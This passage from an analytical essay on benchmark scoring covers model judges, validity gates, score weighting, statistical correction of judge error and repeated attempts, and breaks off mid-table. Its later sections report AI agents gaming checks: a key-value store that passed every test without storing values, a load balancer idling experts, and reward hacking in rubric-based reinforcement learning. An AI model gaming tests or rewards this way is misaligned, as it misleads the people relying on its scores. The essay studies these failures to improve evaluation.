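| INTELLECT | 0.411 | 0.401 | 0.607 | 29% |

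In De Curtò and colleagues' study, the four best models showed no statistically significant differences in total score. Only the judge's ratings separated them, and that separation was mostly a gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and the other three. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the judge reveals real differences that the computed measures miss.

DeepSeek's lead of about 0.10 is probably not random noise. If ratings of individual parts had a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error on a difference between two models would be about 0.07. The gaps among the other three models, 0.01 or less, would be well within that margin. DeepSeek's lead could still reflect a consistent bias if the judge gives its parts higher ratings for features an engineer wouldn't care about. The judge also suggested corrections between rounds, so a high rating may partly reflect how well a model followed them.

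INTELLECT's rating is a better reason for doubt, because it was the weakest model overall but got the second-highest rating from the judge. De Curtò and colleagues suggest that its parts look plausible but have faulty geometry. A simpler explanation is that only parts that exist can be rendered, so its average may cover mostly the 29% of parts that succeeded, which were probably the easy ones. Apart from DeepSeek, models with fewer valid parts generally have higher ratings, which fits this explanation. Comparing all the models on the same parts would settle the question. Having engineers rank the four leaders' parts without knowing which model made them would show whether DeepSeek's lead is real.

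The computed score for the rendered image is biased too, because 30% of it depends on how much of the rectangle around its outline a part fills. Seen from above, a perfect cylinder fills only 79% of its square, so it loses points for its shape. This may partly explain why the best models scored 0.04 to 0.07 lower on cylinders than on plates and brackets.

### Order, style and family

A judge comparing two images should give the same answer when the images swap places. Zhu and colleagues tested six open-weight vision-language models on pairs of images that their designers had compared. The models picked the same position in both orders, regardless of which image was there, in 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. With inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, the best model agreed with the majority of designers 53.9% of the time, barely above chance. The largest model had about 33 billion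 parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading models. The task was also harder than OpenDesign's because all the images came from four strong generators.

The same problem appears with larger sets of images. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose among generated images for culturally specific prompts. Each of four images appeared in every position, so a model unaffected by order would have chosen the first one shown 25% of the time, but this model chose it 52.5% of the time. Accepting only choices that stay the same when the images are reordered helps. In a variant where the model named just its favourite, this raised its advantage over random choice from 0.047 to 0.123, but the model answered consistently for only 46% of prompts. A benchmark that reported this share would show how often its judge chose based on the images rather than their order.

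Swapping the images doesn't remove a preference for a style, which may come from the grading instructions. OpenDesign's criteria for visual elements include the effective use of modern features "such as lighting, transparency, and gradients". A law firm's page with plain black type on white might therefore lose points even if that style suits the firm.

There is less evidence on whether judges favour models from their own family. Wang and colleagues looked for this in *Text2CAD-Bench*, where GLM-4.6V graded its relative GLM 4.7, and the students' scores showed no systematic favouritism. In OpenDesign, GPT-5 gave its own pages 81.03 and Claude Sonnet 4's 81.05. *AGENCYBENCH* is harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro came third of nine overall but first on both games and web pages, where Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied half the score. Gemini 3 Pro may be good at visual work, or the judge may have favoured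 it. Grading the same screenshots with another company's model would help to separate the two explanations.

### Can a judge learn taste?

Some researchers think taste can be learned from enough ratings. The *TASTE* results give this view some support, since designers agreed with each other more than chance would predict on every criterion. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on their designers' votes, and it predicted the majority choice 61.1% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the best ready-made scorer.

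They compare the network's result with a ceiling of 74.1% for a single designer, which makes the network look worse than it is. The 74.1% counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority, and five people voting at random would score about 69% by that measure. When each designer is compared with the majority of the other four, the same votes give only about 60% agreement, counting ties as half. The network therefore already does about as well as another designer might. However, some of its skill may come from recognising the four generators' typical looks, so it needs testing on images from a fifth generator.

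The opposing view is that averaged ratings reward a safe, uniform style. If 60% of designers prefer light themes, a judge that has learned the majority view will choose the light page every time, and an agent trained on those choices gets no reward for making a dark one. The score then doesn't reflect the preferences of the other 40%.

*DesignPref* comes closest to supporting this view. Peng and colleagues trained a separate model for each designer and compared these with one model trained on everyone's votes, which had about 20 times as much data. The personal models predicted their designer's choices 60.2% of the time and the pooled model 57.5%. The gap is small, and the pooled model was better at predicting how strong a preference would be. The pooled model also hadn't learned plenty of the taste that designers share. Two designers agreed 62% of the time, so a judge that always picked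 the majority's choice would match individual designers at least that often.

A single average represents designers poorly if they fall into camps with different tastes. Zhu and colleagues argue that their designers didn't. They looked for cycles, where the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and found fewer than random voting would produce. This rules out some kinds of division, but not the simplest, a split into two opposing camps. If three designers shared one taste and two shared the opposite, the majority would always follow the three, so no cycle would appear.

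The evidence suggests that people share some tastes, which models can learn, and also have personal tastes, which are lost when votes are averaged. It doesn't show that averaging makes designs more alike. To test that, researchers could train one web design model on pooled votes and several others on individual designers' votes, then compare how varied their pages are and how often real clients choose them. In the meantime, leaderboards could show how votes split on each pair alongside the ratings, so that clients could tell a design that everyone finds acceptable from one that a third of people love.

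## Choosing between checks and judgement, and combining their scores

Validity checks, model judges and human graders make different mistakes, so many benchmarks of open-ended work use more than one of them. The designer then has to decide which to use for each criterion and how to combine their scores. Either decision can change which agent ranks first.

| | Validity checks | Model judges | Human graders |
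|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Anything a program can compute | Meaning, completeness and some of appearance, if the judge can see the evidence | Almost anything, including whether they would use the work |
| **Repeatability** | Nearly perfect, unless the result depends on timing or chance | High until someone changes the model or the prompt | Moderate, and lowest on matters of taste |
| **Cost** | High to write, almost nothing to run | High to write a good rubric, then cents or dollars per output | High for every output |
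| **Typical error** | Fails valid work that its author didn't foresee, and passes faults it doesn't measure | Accepts claims without evidence, or adds requirements of its own | Varies with the grader's taste and reading of the brief |
| **Ease of gaming** | Easy wherever a requirement is missing | Fairly easy with confident wording or fake evidence | Harder, though polish can hide faults |

Automatic checks take little work to run but a lot to write. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) note in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the makers of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, spent twice as much effort per task on the evaluator as on the task itself. Rubrics are also expensive to write. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) present 85 engineering tasks, such as sizing the cables for a building. The engineers who wrote tasks from start to finish earned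 an average of $4,663 per task, for work that included the brief, the project files and the rubric.

Han and colleagues also tested a judge's consistency by having Claude Opus 5.5 grade 1,159 runs a second time. It gave the same verdict on 98.7% of the items. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon agreed with it on about 96%, but their scores were 3.3 and 1.3 points higher. Anyone who changes a benchmark's judge therefore has to regrade the old results before comparing them with new ones. A judge can also give the same wrong verdict every time, as Im's customer-service study showed.

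### Assigning criteria to scorers

The usual rule is to let a program decide whatever it can decide reliably. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule. If a question sets a limit that a program can extract and test, the benchmark uses a program to test it. Otherwise it uses a rubric, because a crude check would distort the results. For example, a program can confirm that a beam bends by less than 10 mm. It could also count the bolts in a machine to estimate how easy the machine is to maintain, but a machine with few bolts may still be hard to repair.

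Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, apply the same idea to 233 tasks from 22 existing benchmarks. Each task gets one of three scoring modes, depending on how much of the result rules can verify:

| Mode | Tasks | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 125 | Rules can verify the answer or the files | Doing a job in a Linux terminal |
| Judge | 73 | The work is open-ended or the wording can vary | Answering a question about a photograph |
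| Hybrid | 35 | Some criteria are of each kind | Searching the web for facts in text and pictures |

A hybrid task's score is a weighted sum of the automatic score and the judge's score, with weights that the designers fix in advance.

Adding the two scores only makes sense if they use the same scale. A correct answer to an automatically scored question earns 1, but the judge's instructions recommend about 0.6 to 0.7 for an average acceptable result, with deductions for wordiness and unnecessary steps. Equally good work could earn 1 in one mode and 0.65 in the other. The judge does not seem to have followed this advice on short answers. On the 20 questions about single images, nearly every model's average is a multiple of 5%, as would happen if the judge mostly gave full marks or none. The two scales may differ more on longer work.

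The judge also gave credit for work the models hadn't done. In one case, a model wrote the right answer inside text that looked like a command to save a file, and the judge gave it full marks even though no file was saved. In another, a model reported no anomalies in a table, but the judge credited it with finding two that came from the reference answer in the rubric.

Liu and colleagues added an audit to catch such cases. Simple rules flag positive scores with little sign of actual work, and a second judge from another company decides whether to reduce the score to zero. Of 4,096 evaluations that involved a judge, the rules flagged 182, and the second judge reduced 143 of those scores to zero. On a sample of 100, the average difference from experts' scores fell from 0.098 to 0.049.

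That improvement probably overstates the audit's benefit. The audit changed only 3.5% of the 4,096 scores, so it can't have reduced their average error by more than 0.035. It also covered only positive scores, so it couldn't restore credit that the judge had wrongly withheld. As the unsaved file suggests, an easier improvement is to split the criterion so that a program checks whether the file exists and the judge grades only its contents.

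### Work that is mostly a matter of judgement

Sometimes rules can score very little of the work. *Beyond Binary Correctness* (Chandwani and Gupta, 2026) presents LH-Bench, where agents either turn designs from the application Figma into working web pages or produce video lessons and slides from source documents. The 33 web page tasks have several scorers. Programs confirm that the code builds and that the page loads. A vision-language model compares screenshots with reference images of the original design on eight weighted criteria, from the share of components present (20%) to how buttons react to the mouse (8%). Three model judges read the transcript and grade how the agent worked, using a rubric written by experienced engineers. A human expert also compares pairs of finished pages without knowing which agent made them.

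The three judges agreed more when they used the engineers' rubric (kappa 0.60) than one written by a language model (0.46). Chandwani and Gupta credit the engineers' knowledge. But the engineers' rubric also had four criteria instead of eight, and they described things visible in a transcript, such as whether the agent listed the colours and fonts before building components. A language model told to write four equally concrete criteria might have done as well.

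Agreement between judges also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. The screenshot scores, the transcript scores and the expert's 135 votes all put Google's Gemini CLI last of the three main agents, although the margins of error on the screenshot scores overlap. But on individual runs, the expert and the screenshot judge agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance (a kappa of 0.08). These judges may be good enough to separate a weak agent from a strong one, but they would be nearly useless for picking the better of two pages. A client who needs to do that should ask a person.

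### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose V is 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one, and q is the output's quality from 0 to 1. Agent A produces valid work 90% of the time, and that work has an average quality of 0.5. Agent B produces valid work only 60% of the time, but its valid work has an average quality of 0.9.

| Rule | Score for one output | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
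| All checks must pass | V = T₁ × T₂ × … × T_N | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gate times quality | V × q | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Weighted sum | w × V + (1 − w) × V × q, with w = 0.7 | 0.765 | 0.582 |
| Separate scores | V and q, uncombined | 90% valid, quality 0.5 | 60% valid, quality 0.9 |

The CAD checks of Mallis and colleagues use the first rule, where each T is one check's verdict. ORAgentBench, by Li and colleagues, uses the second for its quality score. Under that rule, A averages 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and B averages 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so B ranks higher. The weighted sum reverses the order, giving A 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.765 and B 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.582.

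Reasonable weights can produce either ranking. A leads whenever validity has a weight above about 0.23, so a designer who chose 0.2 and one who chose 0.3 would publish opposite rankings from the same outputs.

The right rule depends on what happens to the invalid work. Gate times quality treats an invalid output as worthless but harmless. That suits someone who can spot a bad output and throw it away, such as an architect who asks for several concept designs. But suppose each invalid output does damage equal to L, on a scale where a perfect output is worth 1. The average value of an output is then

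value = (share valid × quality when valid) − (share invalid × L)

which is 0.45 − 0.1L for A and 0.54 − 0.4L for B. The two are equal when L is 0.3. If a bad output does damage worth more than 30% of a perfect one, A is the better choice. An airline that publishes crew schedules without a human check would surely be above that threshold.

The weighted sum suits tasks where plain but valid work is already worth a lot. With a weight of 0.7 on validity, a valid output of the lowest quality scores 0.7. That may be reasonable for a staff rota, which mainly has to be workable, but it would be odd for posters. Requiring all checks to pass, with no quality score, makes sense when quality beyond the requirements hardly matters, as with a replacement bracket that only has to fit.

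Separate scores are best for someone choosing an agent for their own purposes, because they can apply their own weights and see strengths that a total would hide. In LH-Bench, Gemini CLI came last of three agents overall on the transcript rubric but first on testing and fixing its own builds. Separate scores often don't produce a winner, though, because no agent is best on every measure. A training run needs a single number, so somebody has to choose the weights.

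Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the share of valid outputs first, then quality with invalid work counted as zero, and cost separately. Their test on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, gives good evidence for keeping cost separate. They combined cost and quality into one score and varied how much quality a given saving was worth. As that exchange rate moved from 0.5 to 2, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs of models swapped places. For the newer models, the combined ranking mostly reflected how cheap they were, and it correlated negatively (−0.35) with the ranking by human contest rating.

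### When a failed check should cost everything

A bridge that falls down should earn nothing for beauty, or for being cheap. Nearly half of PLE's tasks ask for designs that meet legal and physical requirements as cheaply or efficiently as possible, and the scorer grades most of them with

s = 0.4 × p + 0.6 × G × O′

where p is the share of all constraints that the design meets, and G is the gate, which is 1 only if the design meets every hard constraint on safety and feasibility. O′ measures how good the design is. For a cost task it is 0 for a safe design that nobody has tried to optimise and 1 for a design as cheap as the proven minimum. Han and colleagues include the gate because an agent could otherwise raise its score with something unsafe. The easiest way to save money on wiring, after all, is to use cables that are too thin.

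The gate makes a large difference. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, met 91% of the constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items it designed met every hard constraint. The average alone would have made its work look close to professional, even though most of the items had at least one fault in safety or feasibility.

Gates also prevent credit for doing nothing. In some tasks in *Anchor* (2026), the agent has to repair a broken plan and earns points for keeping the result close to the original. An agent that changed nothing would collect those points without repairing anything, so *Anchor* gives zero to any plan that is still broken. *EngiWorld* (2026) gives zero to infeasible engineering designs, and *AutoLab* (2026) gives zero to research and engineering work that fails its correctness check.

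PLE's formula is more lenient than the bridge example suggests, because the gate applies only to the second term. A design that meets 29 of 30 constraints earns 0.4 × 29/30 = 0.387, even if the one it breaks could cause a fire. A safe design that is no cheaper than the unoptimised one earns 0.4. The formula is reasonable for measuring agents' progress, but the design that scores 0.387 is not nearly as good as the one that scores 0.4.

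Strict gates do the most damage when the gate itself is wrong. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) includes a test of whether a misleading hint made a model answer incorrectly. A strict program compared each answer with the stored one, and it rejected correct answers that were followed by a source marker, even though the instructions had asked for the marker. It passed 154 of 400 answers without the hint and none of 400 with it, an apparent drop of 38.5 percentage points. After the researchers deleted the markers and ran the same program again, all 800 answers passed. The apparent effect of the hint came entirely from how often the responses included the marker. In another run, the program rejected answers such as "115 students" because the stored answer was just the number.

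An error in a gate distorts the score much more than the same error elsewhere. If a format check wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, a perfect agent loses 5% of its score when the check is a gate, but only 0.25% when it is one of twenty equally weighted criteria.

Some benchmarks therefore require stronger evidence before giving a zero. In WeaveBench, proof of cheating cancels the whole score, so Li and colleagues let the judge flag cheating only if it quotes the evidence word for word and is at least 85% confident. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), experts grade reports from 0 to 3 on several dimensions, and a zero on any of them rejects the report. On some dimensions, a second reviewer raises a zero to a 1 if the expert's written reasons describe work that is only weak.

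Another option is to cap the score of invalid work instead of setting it to zero. *CANDO* (2026) caps the constraint score of an invalid layout, and PLE gives infeasible site designs at most 50%. A cap still distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but it can rank the wrong agent higher. With a cap of 0.5, an agent with ten polished but infeasible designs could average 0.5, while one with four perfect designs and six worthless ones would average 0.4.

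A sensible compromise uses gates for faults that make the work unusable and handles formatting separately. The scorer can remove harmless differences, such as a source marker, before it compares answers. Or the agent can run the format check before submitting. This reveals nothing about the hidden criteria and should prevent most accidental zeros.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Some benchmarks average quality only over valid outputs. On that measure B scores 0.9 and A scores 0.5, but the comparison leaves out the 40% of tasks where B produced nothing usable.

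The more fundamental problem is that the two averages cover different tasks. Suppose a benchmark has six easy tasks and four hard ones. Agent C completes all ten, with a quality of 0.9 on the easy tasks and 0.4 on the hard ones. Agent D gets 0.8 on the easy tasks and produces nothing valid on the hard ones. The average over valid outputs is 0.7 for C and 0.8 for D, so D appears better even though C did better on every task. Counting failures as zero gives C 0.7 and D 0.48. The vision judge's averages in *Text2CAD-Bench* had the same weakness because they left out every program that failed to run.

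An average can also mislead unintentionally. Chandwani and Gupta exclude runs that failed because of infrastructure faults, and the number of scored runs differs widely between agents. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 Pro leads the screenshot ranking with 4.27 out of 5 over 18 runs, while Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 has 4.19 over 32. If the missing runs were on harder tasks, that small lead could easily be an artefact of which runs were scored. It would be fairer to compare the two agents only on tasks where both have scored runs.

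The human expert's ratings show a related effect, because the expert rated only the winner of each pair. Among the rated winners, 52.4% of Gemini CLI's pages were good enough to pass, compared with 57.9% for Codex with GPT-5.2. These pass rates are similar even though Gemini CLI won 31.1% of its comparisons and Codex won 56.8%.

Leaving out some items can be the right choice, depending on what the evaluation is meant to measure. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models are consistent. On multiple-choice questions, it counts only those the model could answer in their original form, since consistency means little if the model couldn't answer the question to begin with. But each model then has its own set of questions, and a weak model's set probably contains a higher share of easy ones. The resulting rates describe each model fairly well but are a poor basis for ranking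 models.

A benchmark should at least publish the share of valid outputs beside the average. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this and warns against judging a model that rarely gives a usable answer by its agreement score alone. Leaving invalid outputs out of the average hardly matters in that paper, since they made up only 1.51% of the total. Han and colleagues have a good rule for deciding what counts as a failure. They repeat a run that fails because of infrastructure, such as an error at the company hosting the model, but give a zero if the agent finishes without a deliverable that the scorer can grade.

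### When nearly every model passes a check

A check that nearly every model passes can have almost no influence on the ranking, even if it has a large weight. Suppose validity counts for 70% of a score and a model judge's rating of appearance for 30%. Model X is valid 98% of the time and model Y 97%, so validity separates their scores by only 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If each model's average appearance rating has a standard error of 0.05, chance typically moves the weighted difference in their appearance ratings by about 0.02, three times the difference from validity. The order of X and Y would then depend mostly on the judge, despite validity's larger weight. Something like this happened in de Curtò and colleagues' CAD study, where the four best models tied on the computed measures and only the vision judge separated them.

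The criterion that separates models best may also be the least meaningful. *RECOM* (2026) compared automatic measures of how well models answer questions from Reddit. The measures that separated the models most tended to be worse at telling a matching answer from a randomly chosen one. On the measure with the widest separation, the largest gap between two models fell from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09 after the researchers adjusted for answer length. A ranking based on that measure would mostly reflect how much each model writes. The study covers only a few measures, so the pattern is only suggestive.

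Making a check harder can separate the strongest models, but it often leaves the weaker ones indistinguishable. Dong and colleagues rescored each ALE-Bench contest as pass or fail, with the median human as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became statistically indistinguishable. Raising the pass mark to the level of the contest winner separated the newest models, but 89% of the older ones then scored zero on every contest.

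Their solution is to keep the gate and give graded credit for quality, including credit for beating the reference:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

Here J is the measured quantity, such as running time, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is an expert's result. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds at first and an expert reduces that to 50. An agent that also reaches 50 seconds scores 1, and one that reaches 25 scores 2, because it has halved the time twice. The limit of 3 prevents one very large improvement from dominating the average. *EngiWorld*, by contrast, gives at most 1 on tasks that measure improvement over an initial design, so an agent that matches the reference gets the same score as one that far exceeds it.

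On ALE-Bench, the graded score split the top ten into three groups. A graded score also helped on some Terminal-Bench tasks. On one of them, portfolio-optimization, every run by three models passed the test, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, while GPT-6 Astra's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's were both 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution's.

Graded credit requires a measurable quantity, though. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 have tests that compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified. Even where a quantity exists, graded credit doesn't always help. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, medals already distinguished the best models, and the graded score did so less well.

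Where no such quantity exists, a leaderboard can at least avoid ranking agents whose scores are too close to separate reliably. Neighbours in the SWE-bench Verified ranking are typically 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points apart, while a stricter set of tests rejects 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. When Dong and colleagues used those tests to correct the scores, 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs changed order. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so listing these agents as tied would be more accurate than ranking them.

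## Scorer error, repeated attempts and training on the score

A scorer that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of how often an agent succeeds, as long as people have measured how often the scorer is wrong. Suppose people review some outputs and find that a scorer passes 95% of the good ones, which is its true-accept rate, and 25% of the bad ones, which is its false-accept rate. If a share θ of all the outputs is good, the scorer should pass

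observed pass rate = true-accept rate × θ + false-accept rate × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed pass rate − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

Suppose a scorer passes 95% of good outputs and 25% of bad ones. If it passes 60% of an agent's outputs, the share that is actually good is (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.35/0.70, or 50%. In 100 outputs, 47.5 of the 50 good ones and 12.5 of the 50 bad ones would pass, for a total of 60.

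Medical researchers have long used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. METR's normalisation of maintainers' verdicts is the same formula with a false-accept rate of zero.

The formula becomes unreliable when a scorer passes good and bad work at nearly the same rate. In Im's customer-service study, the judge passed 98.5% of the conversations that passed the benchmark and 92.3% of those that failed it. The denominator is the difference between these rates, only about 0.06, so a one-percentage-point error in the observed pass rate moves the estimate by 16 points.

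### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), uses the average difference between the judge's grades and people's grades instead of the two error rates. Suppose a model judge passes 70% of 1,000 outputs. People and the judge then both grade another 100 outputs from the same pool, and people pass 52% while the judge passes 68%. The judge's pass rate is 16 points too high on these 100 outputs, so the estimate for the whole pool is 70 − 16 = 54%.

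The same calculation can start from the human result. People passed 52% of the outputs they reviewed. The judge passed 68% of those outputs and 70% of the rest, which suggests that the reviewed outputs were slightly worse, so the estimate rises by two points to 54%. A tuned version of PPI multiplies this adjustment by a weight, which is smaller when the judge's verdicts are a poor predictor of people's verdicts.

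Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than the correction formula. For yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned version with the best weight is as precise as any method can be. To see how much this matters, suppose that people and the judge both passed 50 of the 100 reviewed outputs, the judge alone passed 18, people alone passed 2, and both failed 30. Their formulas then give:

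| Method | Estimated true rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | ±3 points, ignoring its bias |
| The 100 human reviews alone | 52% | ±10 points |
| Correction formula | 55% | ±13 points |
| PPI | 54% | ±9 points |
| Tuned PPI (weight 0.61) | 53% | ±8 points |

The judge's own figure looks the most precise but is the furthest off. The correction formula does worse than ignoring the judge, because it has to estimate two error rates from about 50 outputs each. Tuned PPI does best, but the judge's 1,000 verdicts add only about as much information as 56 more human reviews would. A judge that agreed with people more often would add more.

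### When the corrections fail

PPI requires the reviewed outputs to be a random sample of the work. If reviewers choose outputs that look suspicious, the judge will probably seem more lenient than it is, and the estimate will be too low. The correction formula allows the share of good work to differ between the reviewed set and the full set, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both.

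Those error rates apply to only one judge, though. When Dücker and colleagues switched their banking grader to a stricter model, the share of criteria it marked as met fell from about 66% to 56%. The bankers themselves marked 66.3% as met. Correcting the new figure with the old model's error rates would give 54%, which is further from the bankers' figure than the uncorrected 56%.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a judge passed more work when most of the sample verdicts in its prompt were passes. Mostly failing examples did not make it stricter, but the study tried only one such set per dataset. The paper recommends balancing the examples, averaging over at least four selections of them, and rechecking the judge against people for each new kind of work.

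A single correction also works only if the scorer errs at the same rate for every agent. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, describes a general-purpose agent that trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline tasks involving database changes. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, so only about half of its attempts received a grade and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. Grading the missing half closed the gap. Publishing the share of attempts that received a grade would have exposed this fault, which an average error rate for both agents would have hidden.

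Another problem is that PPI can do worse than human reviews alone when there are very few of them, according to evidence cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). The paper's software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human reviews. In simulations with at least 15 reviews and judges that were both biased and noisy, the corrected tests kept false alarms at the intended rate, while tests on the raw judge scores produced too many. The simulations covered about 2,000 scenarios per statistical test.

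Finally, both corrections treat the reviewers' judgments as correct. They estimate how often these reviewers would pass the work, and a different group might judge matters of taste differently.

### Repeated attempts with an imperfect check

A corrected pass rate is useful for comparing agents, but it doesn't show which outputs are bad. Someone who needs one good output might instead have the agent keep trying until an output passes a check.

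Suppose 5% of an agent's attempts are good, and the check accepts 95% of good attempts and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are good and 950 are bad. The check accepts 47.5 of each on average, so half of the accepted work is bad. In general,

bad share of accepted work = (bad attempts × false-accept rate) / (good attempts × true-accept rate + bad attempts × false-accept rate)

Making more attempts doesn't change the expected share of accepted outputs that are bad, because it multiplies good and bad acceptances equally. It does raise the chance of getting any accepted output, from 9.5% after one attempt to 63% after ten and 99% after fifty, but an accepted output still has an even chance of being bad. A better agent lowers that chance considerably. If 30% of attempts are good, the check accepts 285 good outputs and 35 bad ones out of 1,000 attempts, so about 11% of the accepted work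 is bad.

False rejects matter less when the agent can try again, so repeated attempts are very useful with a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated attempts, warned that software tests are less thorough than proof checkers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short Python problems. They generated at least 200 solutions per problem with each model, used HumanEval's original tests as the check, and then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted solutions were correct. Weaker models had a higher share of false accepts. For some of them, even the accepted solutions were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could bring them up to its single-attempt accuracy.

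The share of false accepts also rose with the number of attempts. The formula doesn't predict this rise because it describes a single task, while a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks, on which half of the attempts are good, and 50 hard ones, on which only 1% are good. With the same check as before, about 13% of the accepted work is bad after one attempt per task. If the agent can make up to 20 attempts per task, it gets something accepted on nearly every easy task and on 70% of the hard ones. Most of the work accepted on the hard tasks is bad, so the bad share of all accepted work rises to 38%.

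Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct solution one point and subtracted a penalty for each false accept. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts at all. For some model families, false accepts rose slowly, so more attempts were worthwhile. These results come from old models and tiny programs, and much of the effect came from programming problems whose tests were poor. Today's agents would solve most of these problems on the first attempt, but the same arithmetic applies to any task on which they rarely succeed.

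### A database that stored nothing

So far we have assumed that the check's error rates stay fixed as the agent makes repeated attempts, but they can get worse if the agent adapts to the check. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name, or key, and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its test values by a predictable rule, so the agent's program kept only the starting number for that rule and recalculated each value when a test requested it. The program would have lost any value that didn't follow the rule,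 such as a customer's phone number.

Krentsel and colleagues explain such failures with two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they write down. Nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, presumably because it seemed too obvious. The model gap is the difference between test conditions and real-world conditions ("model" here means a model of the environment, not an AI model). In this case, the test values were predictable, unlike the values real users supply.

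The predictable test values and the unwritten requirement need different fixes. Unpredictable values alone would have defeated this shortcut, but the agent might then have kept the values only in temporary memory, where a crash would erase them, unless the task also required them to survive a crash. Stating that requirement without changing the test values would have helped only if a reviewer had read the code, because the shortcut would still have passed the tests.

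Sometimes the requirement gap is enough by itself to make a score misleading. In another case, an optimiser had to balance the load between "experts", the specialised parts of an AI model. It improved its score by sending some experts no work, which was possible because the objective measured balance but did not require every expert to be used.

A check can also miss a violation of a stated requirement under conditions the tests are meant to cover, as happened with the damaged CAD models that passed every check. Krentsel and colleagues call this the evaluation gap, and more thorough testing or a formal proof can in principle close it. The other two gaps usually can't be closed completely, except for narrow problems. For example, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so a program can test them all, though that still wouldn't show whether the circuit overheats.

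A human engineer could also cheat on a benchmark, but would probably recognise that a database has to store data. An agent may lack that knowledge or fail to apply it, and it can try thousands of variations against the same test. If a shortcut raises the score, the search will tend to keep it, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

### Training on a judge's score

In reinforcement learning, the score changes the model itself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the danger with a simple equation:

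judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise raises some scores and lowers others, so it mostly averages out, but bias doesn't. If a judge gives longer answers an extra point, the model can earn that point by writing more, even if its answers don't improve.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria before training. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. The panel's grades were used only to measure the results, not to train the model.

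Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. This is good evidence that a judge's error rate before training can be a poor predictor of its error rate afterwards, at least for a weak judge.

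A stronger judge didn't fully solve the problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but the same panel models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

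The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. This is a requirement gap, because nobody had listed all the ways an answer can be bloated or wrong. The evidence is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and no people compared the final answers. The models judging without a rubric might also dislike long answers more than patients or doctors would.

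The choice of judge can affect what a model learns even when the rubric stays the same. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers.

| Training judge | HealthBench score |
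|---|---|
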